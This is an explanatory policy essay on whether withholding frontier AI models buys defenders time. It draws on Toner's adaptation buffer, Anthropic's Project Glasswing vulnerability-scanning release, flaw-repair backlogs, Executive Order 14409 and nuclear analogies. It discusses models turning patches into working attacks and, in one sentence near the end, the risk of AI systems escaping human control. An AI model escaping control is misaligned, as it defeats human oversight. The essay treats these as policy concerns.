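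Toner's argument against lasting denial is persuasive, since a regime that had to find copied weights would need to search a great many private computers. How soon such searches would be needed depends on how fast costs fall, which is uncertain. But Toner supports keeping new models private for a while, and she suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. Her dispute with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is mainly about how long denial should last.

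She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Limited denial can lengthen it by delaying wide availability, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting adaptation start sooner, for example when a developer's trials show that a model is close to helping novices make a pathogen.

### What defenders can do with the time

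Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued that controls on AI capabilities would become less feasible as more developers could afford to train advanced models. They describe a chain in which a capability is developed, spreads, is used, causes an initial harm, and then has a wider impact. Denial acts on development and spread, while adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the later steps. The table applies this chain to an attack on a power grid.

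| Type of adaptation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt | Cooperation between countries to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Makes an attempt less likely to succeed | Finding and repairing software flaws |
| Remedy | Limits the damage from a successful attack | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

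A remedy such as a hospital generator works whichever flaw attackers used to cut the power, and it would also help in a storm. Repairing a flaw protects only against attacks that need it. But adaptation can be slow even when everyone knows the danger. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades.

Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article for the Arms Control Association, that verification modelled on nuclear arms control is no longer enough, because once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce the model's safeguards or verify what it is for. They add that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor such models and could not update its guidance fast enough.

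They suggest treating the risk like pollution, as a cost that developers impose on the public. Developers and users would pay a tax that rose with a model's evaluated potential to help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The revenue could pay for monitoring and other countermeasures, and developers could reduce their tax by building tools for defenders. Governments could also form a club that gave responsible developers tax credits and easier trade in chips.

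Pan and Cheng concede that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to price them precisely. The tax would also be hard to collect on a model that a foreign company gives away. The tax looks more useful for funding adaptation than for stopping dangerous releases.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a staged release in 2026. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software and withheld it from everyone else. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class to the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June. A week later the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards.

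It is unclear how much capability the restriction withheld. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. If he is right, defenders could have started searching with public models, and Anthropic was mainly withholding skill at turning flaws into attacks.

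The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first weeks, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of the results (Openwall, 2026, quotes the totals for 22 May). The security company VulnCheck analysed the 2 November version in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain each project, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

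| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, including those fixed | 1,596 | 5,083 |
| Marked fixed | 97 | 217 |

The share of reported flaws marked fixed fell from 6 percent to 4 percent. At that period's rate of about 22 fixes a month, clearing the remaining reports would take 18 years.

More flaws have been fixed than the ledger shows. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic admits that it probably misses some of these repairs. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a different Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three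 weeks.

The contrast is mostly between organisations with paid staff who can change their own code and volunteers who receive reports from outside. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and many reports wasted their time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found many duplicates among the flaws it had reported and stopped counting them in November. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scanning service. Anthropic says 94 percent of reviewed findings prove valid, but a valid finding can still be a duplicate or too minor to matter.

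### Half a year and a long queue

By mid-October anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on some hacking tests. The buffer for this kind of attack therefore lasted about half a year.

The time that denial buys is long enough to repair one software flaw. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, though the figure presumably covers only finished repairs and so leaves out the slowest. By convention, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch is released before publishing the details, so that users can install it. If no patch appears, the finder publishes after 90 days.

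Repairing thousands of flaws takes much longer because people have to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that in six months the company could manually review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take nearly two more years even if the model found nothing new.

A simple relation shows what would help:

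repairs before the ability spreads = repairs per month × (length of buffer − time to get started)

If defenders can make 100 repairs a month, need two months to get started and have a six-month buffer, they will make 400 repairs. Either two more months of denial or an immediate start would raise the total to 600, while doubling the pace would raise it to 800. When the buffer is already several months long, paying more people to check and repair software may therefore achieve more than keeping the model secret a little longer.

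AI could speed up the repairs too, but it can't yet do them reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to patch six serious and complex flaws. Both had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, chose hard cases, so simpler flaws may be easier to patch. Still, their result suggests that skilled engineers will remain a bottleneck for the flaws that matter most.

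The number of repairs is also a crude measure of safety. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. A few repairs to software that runs hospitals could matter more than hundreds elsewhere, provided the hospitals install them. Installing patches slowly has become more dangerous, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and models such as GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn that patch into a working attack.

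### The American head start

The United States made staged access a national policy on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for agencies to design a voluntary process. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If it does, the government reviews the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the developer decides when to release the model more widely.

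The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Tech Policy Press disputes part of this account because the May draft also ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order was signed, the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, so developers may not see the process as entirely voluntary.

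Thirty days is twice the average time taken to patch a serious flaw, but only a third of the usual disclosure period. Most companies that need to make repairs would not have the model during those 30 days. Trusted partners get it next, before the public does. That second period matters more for repairs, but the order sets no minimum length for it. The order's other measures may do as much for defence as early access does. It sets up the clearinghouse for repairs and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

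Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the unpublished framework for carrying out the order covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models.

The exemption for open-weight models makes some sense because they usually trail closed ones by some months, so reviewing the closed models should reveal most dangerous abilities first. The strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, and their developers have little reason to submit them to the NSA. But the exemption depends on open models continuing to trail. If an American developer released the weights of the first model with some new hacking skill, the framework would have provided no advance warning.

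### Who gets the head start

Early access gives partners an advantage because they can secure their products before competitors can and learn what the next generation of models can do. Axios reported that it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) objects that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out.

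The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. The paper recommends using independent research centres as assessors and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes seem worth making, and publishing the criteria would not reveal the classified test. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it defends American networks but can use unrepaired flaws to break into foreign ones.

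Anthropic has widened access over time. It offers open-source projects free scans, and in October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Wider access is fairer but makes leaks more likely, so any staged release has to balance fairness against the risk of leaks.

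### Threats without a quick defence

Software is unusually easy to repair because one patch can go to every computer that needs it. An engineered pathogen would be much harder to defend against. In 2020, the first fully tested vaccine was approved almost eleven months after the new coronavirus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, but a half-year buffer would have ended well before the approval. Defenders preparing for an engineered pathogen might not even know which one to make a vaccine against.

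Toner's suggestions for biology therefore rely on general measures: screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert and offers these only as a sketch. Screening could start fairly quickly, but the drugs could take many years. Each month of delay adds less protection in biology than in software, but the harm is so large that a longer delay may still justify large sacrifices. This is the strongest argument for stricter denial, although it doesn't make lasting denial more feasible.

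The buffer could also shrink without warning. Toner mentions that a new technique might make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and then withholding the next model would not help. She also doubts that adaptation could keep up if AI advanced fast enough to create several new threats at once. She does not apply her argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

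### What nuclear denial bought

Nuclear denial also delayed weapons programmes, but governments used the delay more for diplomacy than for defence. Shelters and missile defences never came close to making a large nuclear attack tolerable. The delay was valuable because a government might decide in the meantime not to build the bomb.

Brazil and Argentina both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, while suppliers withheld much of the technology they wanted. Both learned to enrich uranium anyway, but neither had a bomb by the time civilian rule returned. The two countries then opened their plants to each other and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. The political change might have come even without denial.

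Delay leaves less room for this kind of persuasion in AI. A terrorist group is unlikely to change its mind, and no government can recall a model's weights once they are public. Diplomacy could still influence the few governments whose developers might publish the next dangerous model. But between April and October 2026, while Mythos Preview's abilities were becoming available to anyone, the United States and China did not agree to withhold any model.
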